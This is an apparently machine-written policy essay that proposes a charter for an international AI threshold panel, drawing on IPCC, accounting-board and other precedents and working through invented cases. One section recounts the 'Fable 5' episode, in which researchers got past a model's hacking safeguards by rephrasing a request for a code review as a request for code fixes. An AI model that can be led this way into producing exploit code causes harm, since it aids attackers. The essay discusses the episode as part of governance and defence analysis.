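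In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper by the geologist V. K. Raina, who argued that the country's glaciers were not retreating abnormally fast. Pachauri, still the IPCC's chair, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Raina's paper had its own weaknesses, but four glaciologists soon traced the 2035 date to its sources in a letter to the journal *Science*. On 20 January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret and admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence. The claim had never appeared in the summary that governments approve line by line.

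The apology came weeks after hackers published climate scientists' emails, and it did not end the criticism. That March, Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University, led the review. His committee reported in August that the process had been successful overall but needed stronger management. It criticised the slow response to the error and the lack of a conflict-of-interest policy. It recommended that the editors who oversee each chapter's review make sure authors answer reviewers' comments, and that a chair serve for only one assessment.

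In 2010 and 2011, governments adopted most of this. The IPCC now has an executive committee that can act between meetings, a conflict-of-interest policy, stricter rules on sources outside scientific journals, and a written procedure for correcting errors. Anyone can report a suspected error, and the IPCC publishes the correction. Governments did not adopt the proposal to put outsiders on the executive committee, and Pachauri stayed until 2015.

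It's harder to show that the review restored trust. Governments approved the next assessment and drew on it for the 2015 Paris Agreement, so the people who had to act on the reports evidently still accepted them. Committed opponents did not change their minds. In February 2011 the US House of Representatives voted to end American funding for the IPCC, in a spending bill that the Senate rejected.

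The outside review helped because its members had no stake in the mistake. They could convincingly tell the IPCC's critics that the mistake did not discredit the whole process, which Pachauri could no longer do. An AI panel should have such reviewers under contract before it needs them. The rule against members judging challenges to their own work should also cover objections from governments, and the panel should publish its answers to them.

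### The accounting board in October 2008

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, writes the accounting rules that listed companies in the EU and many other countries use. In 2008 its rules required banks to value their trading assets at current market prices, so as the financial crisis spread, falling prices immediately showed up as losses. American rules let banks move assets out of the trading category in rare circumstances, and European governments complained that their banks were at a disadvantage.

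EU law requires the European Commission to endorse each of the board's standards before European companies have to follow it. That October, the Commission prepared to write its own exemption, known as a *carve-out*, within days if the board did not act. The EU was the board's most important user, and losing it could have ended the effort to create a single set of global rules.

The International Accounting Standards Board normally publishes a draft and invites comments for months. On 13 October 2008, with its trustees' consent, it skipped this step and let banks reclassify assets, backdated to 1 July. Two members dissented in writing. The chair, David Tweedie, later told British MPs that he had considered resigning. The change let Deutsche Bank avoid about €845 million of write-downs and report a quarterly profit instead of a loss. Peter Fiechter (2011) found in *Reclassification of Financial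 Assets under IAS 39* that about a third of 219 European banks used the option in their 2008 accounts.

Tweedie's board could defend the new rule on the grounds that it was close to the American one and that a European carve-out might have been wider and lasted longer. But the board had also shown governments that a threat could get a rule changed within a week.

Its trustees later changed the rules so that they can approve a shorter comment period in exceptional cases, but nobody can waive it. In 2009 they also created a monitoring board of public authorities, including the European Commission and the American and Japanese financial regulators, which approves the appointment of trustees. This gave governments a formal channel, but also more influence. The accounting board used the shorter comment period in 2020, when the pandemic led landlords to grant rent concessions that were hard to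 account for. It took comments for 14 days and issued the change within about five weeks of publishing its draft.

An AI panel could face the same threat from any large market that gives the panel's thresholds legal force, especially if a finding hurt a national champion. Its charter should let it revise a threshold quickly, but only after at least a few days of public comment. The panel should also publish any demand from a government, including the deadline and the threat. Many people thought the rule at issue in the Commission's demand was flawed, and publishing the demand would have let outsiders judge its merits separately from the pressure.

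### The UN AI panel's missing rules

The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart each have a *plenary*, a meeting of all member governments that sets the body's rules. The UN AI panel has no plenary, and the General Assembly resolution that founded it doesn't specify how it should adopt its rules. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. The two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to write and apply all the rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Most of the 40 members have little experience of UN procedure, and they meet mainly online.

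During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a light role in guiding the panel's administration and governance, and a greater say in nominations. Developed countries strongly opposed any way for governments to influence the panel. Oweke negotiated for the bloc of 134 developing countries, so he isn't neutral, but he also warns that too much government involvement can damage a panel's credibility.

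Government-made rules would have spared the co-chairs from designing the conflict policy that applies to them, but the IPCC's experience supports the developed countries, because a plenary that sets the rules can also block them. In March 2026 the IPCC's members could not approve the minutes of their three previous meetings, partly because they disagreed about whether to name the countries that had spoken. A threshold panel could avoid both problems if governments adopted its rules once, at its founding, and could amend them only by a two-thirds vote.

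The panel's secretariat is another weak point. Governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help, with no influence on the contents of reports. They were unwilling to give the job to the UN's digital technology office, and wanted to draw on all the UN agencies that work on AI. But these agencies have their own policies to promote, and Oweke describes them competing for shrinking donations and lobbying governments to enlarge their mandates. An agency that helps schedule meetings, arrange reviewers and prepare drafts can steer a report without giving orders. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but the panel has little protection against it beyond its members' vigilance.

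### If the states with the leading developers stay out

The United States opposes international rules on AI more firmly than international discussion of it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In the same week, Trump told the General Assembly that he wanted an AI system to help verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. A panel that began with thresholds for weapons might therefore be more likely to get American cooperation than one with a broad mandate.

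The European Union has so far failed to persuade Trump, but it is trying again after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, thinks working with Congress offers an opening, though a slow one. Congress can't join a treaty by itself, because a president has to submit it and two thirds of the Senate has to agree.

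If the United States did not join the panel, member states could still require any company selling a frontier model in their markets to meet the panel's thresholds, wherever it trained the model. The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign providers in this way. This would give American developers a reason to cooperate even if their government didn't. But the requirement would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, and it would do little about one that anyone can download from a website abroad.

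Acting on the panel's findings would invite retaliation. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against countries and negotiators who supported a plan by the UN's shipping agency to cut emissions, and governments delayed the plan. AI exports matter more to the US government than ship fuel does. Member states could partly protect themselves by passing the necessary laws in advance, so that a finding would take effect without a new vote in which each country could be threatened separately. They would also have to agree beforehand on a joint response to tariffs, and some smaller members would probably still give way.

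The panel should keep its seats open to American scientists, as the IPCC has done, even if their government nominates nobody. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, suggests that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should organise scientific consensus itself. Governments would have fewer ways to pressure a conference, but he acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding.

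People who work on climate policy disagree about whether an absent superpower makes agreement easier. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council told Carbon Brief that Trump's negotiators would only have caused trouble. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator, replied in effect that the United States had often brokered compromises, so the remaining countries may find it harder to agree. An AI panel could have the added problem of China joining while the United States stays out. American officials could then dismiss any finding against an American model as a Chinese manoeuvre, so the panel would need to be able to point to findings against Chinese models too.

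### Why governments should still take part

The best argument for involving governments is that they comply more readily with decisions they helped to shape. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow and sometimes removes important material, but afterwards no government that took part can easily tell climate negotiators that it disputes the summary. Mach and colleagues describe this as joint ownership of the knowledge. Ministers could more easily dispute a summary that scientists wrote alone, even if it were better.

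This is plausible but hard to test. Governments that take part in the IPCC may be the ones that already care about the climate. The United States approved the summaries of six assessments, then left. Involvement seems to make it more awkward for a government to reject a finding, which helps much more when the government worries about its reputation.

Under the arrangements proposed here, governments would make the value judgements in each threshold, and could send the panel questions and comment on its test methods. A minister who had helped choose the 10-percentage-point margin for the novice trial would find it hard to call that margin a foreign imposition, but would have no say in whether a particular model had crossed it.

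### A checklist of safeguards

Each lever needs its own safeguard, and none of them is complete.

| Pressure point | Safeguard | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pooled contributions under a fixed formula, paid four years ahead, with no more than a fifth from one source; the old budget continues if governments can't agree on a new one | Several large contributors stop paying together |
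| Secretariat | Its own staff, whom the panel's director hires and no other UN office can instruct | The host country refuses visas |
| Agenda and timing | Deadlines for findings and threshold reviews in the charter | Governments ignore a finding that arrives on time |
| Text | Written comments from governments, which the panel publishes with its replies; no power of approval | Private pressure on individual members |
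| Membership | Single terms; dismissal only by the tribunal | A government punishes a member after her term |
| Withdrawal | A year's notice, during which dues and duties continue; scientists from that country keep their seats | A government leaves at once and dares the others to respond |
| Errors | A public log; members who did not work on the finding answer each reported error within 30 days | The same bad trial misleads both groups |
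| The panel itself | An outside review every four years, by reviewers whom the science academies choose | The panel or its members shelve the recommendations |

If a panel had relied on one government for 30 percent of its money, the cap on contributions would force it to raise the difference elsewhere or do less. The cap would still be worthwhile because it would limit the harm if a large donor left. The IPCC is now dealing with the loss of such a donor.

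The outside review should start automatically on its due date. The IPCC's rules require a review of its principles at least every five years, but the pandemic delayed the one due in 2020. When governments took it up in March 2026, they could not agree on its scope or a deadline, and they put it off to future sessions "as appropriate".

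## A worked charter for an AI threshold panel

The rules below assume a panel with 30 member states. They also assume a small tribunal, whose members have no other role, to settle disputes over conflicts of interest, dismissals and challenges. Each rule comes with its precedent. A rule marked "weak" has little evidence behind it and is followed by the alternative.

1. The panel has 20 voting members, five each in model testing, hacking, biological weapons and trial design. At least three come from each UN region, and no more than two may be citizens of any one country or work there. A reserve list fills a vacancy from elsewhere if the region has nobody qualified, because the continental shelf commission's reserved seats have sometimes stood empty. Weak: the UN AI panel has 40 members, which would spread the reading but cost more.
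2. The panel's secretariat runs an open call and publishes its shortlist with reasons. States can object to a candidate in writing, and outside reviewers reply before the states vote on the whole list by simple majority. The General Assembly approved the UN AI panel's list by 117 votes to 2, though nobody had published the reasons.
3. Members serve one four-year term, and half of the first group leave after two years. Only the tribunal can dismiss a member, and never for a vote or an opinion. The Stockholm Convention's review committee staggered its first terms in the same way. Weak: the EU AI panel uses renewable two-year terms, which keep knowledge fresher.
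4. Nobody votes within two years of working for a developer or taking its money. Members whose employer or laboratory has a developer's support sit out its cases, and at most five members may have such ties. Others can advise as invited specialists, as at the cancer agency IARC. Weak: EFSA also uses two years, but the FDA voting data can't show that waiting removes a bias. The EU AI panel has no waiting period.
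5. Governments choose the harm, the actor, the safety margin and the consequence in each threshold. They have six months to reach consensus before a two-thirds vote, and the panel's default applies meanwhile. The panel chooses the tests. It reviews every threshold after six months. The ozone treaty's adjustments kept up with the science, while the IAEA's "provisional" plutonium figure has not moved since 1977.
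6. Seven members can demand a developer's evidence, and the developer has ten days to hand it over or object to the tribunal. Five members drawn by lot read everything within 14 days and sign a public certificate. If a developer withholds something the finding depends on, the model counts as having crossed the threshold. A third of the EU AI panel can also request files, but the AI Office can refuse.
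7. Members have ten days after the certificate to reach consensus. The chair then calls a simultaneous vote, and a majority of those entitled to vote decides, with at least 12 voting. A tie means that the model has crossed the threshold. The chrysotile dispute has lasted nearly twenty years without such a deadline.
8. The panel publishes the vote count. Dissenters have five days to file up to 500 words, which appear with the majority's reply, and an outside reviewer answers staff complaints within 30 days. The OPCW left its inspectors' objections out of its Douma report, and one of them leaked.
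9. A finding that a model has crossed a threshold takes effect at once, and each member state's regulator has 14 days to announce what it is doing. The finding lapses if two thirds of the states reject it within 60 days and publish their reasons. A developer can challenge the trial but not the threshold. The seabed authority's council needs a similar majority to reject a plan its experts support, and WADA shields its list from athletes' challenges. Weak: an advisory panel would face less pressure and probably attract more states.
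10. A state may be stricter than the panel without explaining itself to the others. A laxer state must publish its reasons, and other states may restrict its models if the reasons are poor. The WTO's food rules put the burden on stricter countries, which suits trade better than safety. Weak: none of the bodies compared earlier has tried the reverse, and the rival is to let every state choose freely.
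11. If someone reports that a released model's safeguards have failed, five readers decide within three days, by three votes, whether to suspend it. The suspension ends after 14 days unless the whole panel has voted to keep it. WHO's divided committee delayed the coronavirus declaration by eight days in January 2020. Weak: national governments could handle emergencies alone, and they can act within hours.
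12. States pay by a fixed formula, four years ahead, with no more than a fifth from any one of them, and the old budget continues if they can't agree on a new one. Members who did not work on a finding answer reported errors within 30 days. Outsiders review the panel every four years, and whenever another treaty adopts its thresholds. The states can amend these rules by two thirds. The climate panel's budget talks and the WTO's adoption of Codex standards are the warnings here.

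An ordinary case can take 34 days from the demand for evidence to the vote.

### How published designs differ

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from Oxford, is the nearest published design. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states for three-year terms. The council would approve 15 to 20 experts for renewable two-year terms. It would also approve the experts' annual report, which it could amend by a two-thirds vote. Four working groups would write the underlying assessments, and the one on capabilities and risks could suggest thresholds.

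The charter also lets two thirds of the states overrule the experts, but only by publicly rejecting a finding. If states could edit findings, they could publish a conclusion the panel didn't reach under the panel's name. That danger is much smaller for a long annual survey, which is what Morse and colleagues had in mind. They also want reports to include every credible position, which is good advice for a survey, but a panel making a threshold finding has to choose one.

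Their design is better in one respect, because it would keep current government employees off the expert committee as well as people with industry ties, while rule 4 covers only industry. Governments have as much at stake as developers, so rule 4 should also bar government employees from voting, with an exception for professors at state universities. Staff of state testing institutes could still be invited specialists.

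*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) describes a fact-finding body modelled on the IPCC, with no regulatory power. The panel would protect companies' intellectual property so that they would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. Two of the seven authors, Mustafa Suleyman and Dario Amodei, ran AI companies, and a panel without powers suits such companies. The design is still reasonable, since developers may show an adviser things they would hide from a regulator. The published summary leaves funding, governance and international support for later discussion.

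Ho and colleagues would put scientific consensus and standard-setting in separate institutions. The charter combines them in one body and divides the work between experts and states. An advantage of separate institutions is that the scientific work could survive if the standard-setting failed. Ho and colleagues also sketch a Frontier AI Collaborative to give poorer countries access to advanced models, and suggest that sharing benefits could persuade states to take part. The charter offers states very few such benefits.

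| | Charter above | Morse and colleagues | Suleyman and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Make value judgements; can reject findings | Approve experts and report; can amend it | Kept at a distance from the science | Could run both bodies |
| Industry | Advises without voting | Own council; at most three people per working group | Contributes experts and information | Might help to monitor compliance |
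| Legal effect | Immediate | None | None | Standards, perhaps with monitoring |
| Evidence | On demand | Existing research and regular talks with companies | Shared voluntarily | Partly from monitoring, if states allow it |

### June 2026: the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, found a way round Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic.

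According to *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading laboratory's models, not only Anthropic's.

The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, says the company refused (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw a security threat. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff, from both versions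 without a licence. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the danger, and the government had offered only verbal evidence. One of the letter's legal grounds was a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter never explained which military uses the models made possible. Using a model over the internet had not previously counted as an export under the law. A customer sued on 23 June.

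Anthropic showed the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who describes it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but agreed to "fix this code", and the researchers then turned its fixes into test scripts by hand. In one case the model wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried could do the same, including its own smaller Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. Sacks said the same bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

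The public evidence favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company or from an expert it chose to consult. The strongest evidence is Anthropic's report that the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The department let listed American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls without criteria, a hearing or an appeal.

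Suppose the charter had been in force, with the United States as a member:

| Date | What happened | Under the charter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both versions | The panel had already tested the model with its safeguards off, and independent testers had checked the safeguards |
| 11 June | Jassy told Bessent about the bypass | Amazon also reports it to the panel, which draws five readers |
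| 12 June | Lutnick's letter arrived; both versions went offline | The letter locks out foreign readers, who work from Amazon's records and try its prompts on other models |
| 14 June | Both versions were offline | The readers publish their decision on a suspension |
| 28 June | Fable 5 was still offline | Any suspension by the readers ends unless the panel has confirmed it |
| 30 June | Commerce lifted the controls | The panel has no decision left to make |

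The panel would have given a public answer on 14 June, 16 days before the controls ended, and neither Anthropic nor the government would have picked the people who gave it. The readers would probably have declined to suspend the model, since other models could do the same things. They would also have had to certify that they couldn't run Fable themselves.

It is much less clear that the answer would have brought the models back sooner. The order was "not based on any formal testing process or agreed-upon thresholds", according to the journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). A panel would have supplied both. But the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract and reportedly had no plans to control comparable models from other companies, so a certificate might not have changed its mind.

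If Washington had waited for the readers, it would have left the bypass open for up to three days. That would have done little harm in this case, but three days could be a very long time if the next bypass is serious. The ordinary procedure would have been useless because the vote could have come as late as 15 July.

Two of the rules fail here. Rule 10 lets a state be as strict as it likes, on the assumption that strictness mostly burdens its own citizens. But a strict state that hosts a leading developer can cut off everybody else. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order because it hurt defenders. A state that cuts off other members' access should have to give the panel its evidence within three days and let the readers use the model, whatever their nationality. It wouldn't have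 to restore access, but it would have to defend its reasons.

The other failure is that the eight fields of a threshold include no standard for how good the safeguards must be. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. The panel tests with safeguards off, so it would almost certainly have found before release that the underlying model crossed a hacking threshold. But the June dispute was about whether the safeguards were good enough. The wording "Independent testers have checked the safeguards" doesn't specify what counts as passing, and Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model impossible to trick.

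Each threshold therefore needs a ninth field, filled in by governments, for how serious a bypass has to be before the model comes off the market. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has started drafting a score that the panel could use with one change. It rates how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic counts weaker AI models among the existing tools, so the same bypass would score lower as every company's models improve. The panel should instead measure the gain against a fixed baseline without AI, as it does for novices.

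That would have made June harder for Anthropic, whose main defence was that other models could do the same. It would also have made June harder for the government, because the readers would have had to ask the same question about GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Readers could also use the score to sort reports, because Anthropic expects people to find many minor bypasses and a rival could file one every week.

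### Evaluators who disagree

In this invented case, a developer wants to release a model called Tern. Two evaluation companies, Calder and Mirel, have each run the novice trial with 200 people in each group. As before, a model crosses the threshold unless the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the extra success rate is below 10 percentage points.

| Trial | Successes without Tern | Successes with Tern | Gain in points | 90 percent interval | Result |
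|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder | 24 of 200 | 44 of 200 | 10 | 4 to 16 | Crossed |
| Mirel | 22 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 4 | −1.5 to 9.5 | Not crossed |
| Both together | 46 of 400 | 74 of 400 | 7 | 3 to 11 | Crossed |

Neither company necessarily made a mistake. If a model really adds 6 points to a 12 percent success rate, a single trial of this size will show that it has crossed the threshold about 70 percent of the time, so two properly run trials will give different results about two times in five. The annex of tests should therefore require the panel to combine all the registered trials, which also stops either side from choosing the trial it prefers.

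On day 0 the two reports arrive, and seven members demand the developer's files. The developer hands them over on day 10 and objects that two of the laboratory tasks are too easy to stand in for any real step towards a weapon. On day 24 the readers certify that the version of Tern the developer gave Mirel was still refusing one question in six, which the developer calls an oversight. The refusals probably lowered Mirel's figure.

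Members fail to agree in the next ten days, so the chair calls a vote on day 34. Four members don't vote because the developer gives their laboratories free computing. The other 16 split 8 to 8, and a tie counts as a finding that Tern has crossed the threshold. Dissenting members submit their statements by day 39, and regulators announce by day 48 that the developer can't release Tern until independent testers have checked its safeguards.

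A sensible developer would now pay for that check and release Tern some weeks later than planned. It would have much more reason to fight the finding if crossing the threshold meant a ban. But the developer in this example is stubborn and pays for a third trial, in which Mirel uses a version of Tern that doesn't refuse requests. The trial ends around day 110, and the developer asks the panel to reverse its finding.

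The panel can't judge this challenge. The five readers wrote the finding, and members may not judge a challenge to their own work. That leaves 11 of the 16 eligible members, one short of the minimum of 12. If five members had sat out, which rule 4 allows, only ten would be left. The panel needs either about 25 seats or reserve members who can sit in for a single case. Using reserves is cheaper, provided the panel has vetted them beforehand and they meet the same rules on ties.

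The charter also has no suitable way to hear the developer's complaint that the tasks were too easy. Rule 9 lets the developer challenge the trial but not the threshold, and the tasks are in the annex, which isn't clearly part of either. The tribunal's members aren't biologists, and the panel would be judging its own work. The charter should give everyone 30 days to challenge an annex when the panel adopts it, before anyone knows which models it will affect, and outside reviewers should decide those challenges. After that, a developer could argue only that the testers hadn't followed the annex.

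This would leave a bad task in use until the next review, up to six months later, and some developers would suffer for a known mistake. The alternative is to reargue the biology for each model, and WADA's rule prevents that kind of reargument in doping cases.

### A host state that refuses

In the other invented case, a country outside the agreement is home to a leading developer. This is plausible because three quarters of top-end AI computing power is American and another 15 percent is Chinese, according to UN AI panel figures reported in *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control* (Abdulla, 2026). The invented country's parliament makes it a crime to give the threshold panel any information about a model. The developer sells a model called Heron over the internet in all 30 member states.

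On day 0, seven members demand the evidence. On day 10, the developer replies that it would like to provide it, but its staff would go to prison if it did. This may be true, but under rule 6 Heron now counts as having crossed the threshold.

That is harsh on a developer that has no choice, but if the panel made an exception, any government could protect its companies by passing the same law, and the panel would soon receive nothing from anyone. The panel can buy access to Heron like any other customer, but it would then be testing the version that refuses dangerous questions, so a good result would prove little.

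The readers have no files to read, so members go straight to their ten days of discussion. On day 20 they vote that Heron has crossed the threshold, and regulators have until day 34 to respond. The host government threatens tariffs on every state that restricts Heron. Eighteen states block the model, and twelve say they need more time.

By day 80, the 60 days for rejecting the finding have run out. Rejection would have taken 20 votes, and the twelve member states where Heron is still on sale never called for a vote, so the finding stands. Rule 10 requires the twelve to publish their reasons and lets the other members restrict their models, but that penalty only works on countries with developers of their own, and the twelve may have none. Countries without developers would have to lose something else they value, such as a vote on the next thresholds or access to the evaluators that the other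 members pay for, though either would be a weaker penalty than a tariff.

The 18 states that obeyed are also at a disadvantage, because their hospitals and security teams have lost a useful model that companies across the border still have. Ministers would hear about that every day, but they wouldn't hear about an attack that had been prevented by withdrawing Heron.

If the developer had published Heron for download, the panel could have removed the safeguards itself and run the whole trial without anyone's permission. But by the time it had a result, nobody could have recalled the copies. Member states can cut off a model that runs only on the developer's computers, but the panel can't test it properly.

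The design by Suleyman and colleagues might work better here. A government that would never accept a binding finding might still let its companies show their results to a panel with no powers, which would give the panel at least some evidence. Ho and colleagues expected monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, but thought that the great powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. The charter could therefore offer a refusing state a limited arrangement for weapons thresholds. The state's own testing institute would run the panel's protocol, and an institute in a member state would repeat it on the same model, without any files having to leave the developer. The panel would accept the result if the two institutes agreed.

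This works only if the host government lets a foreign institute use the model without its safeguards. In June the American government would not even let Anthropic's Canadian and British employees use Fable 5. The arrangement also does nothing about a model the developer keeps for its own research, because the panel may never learn it exists.
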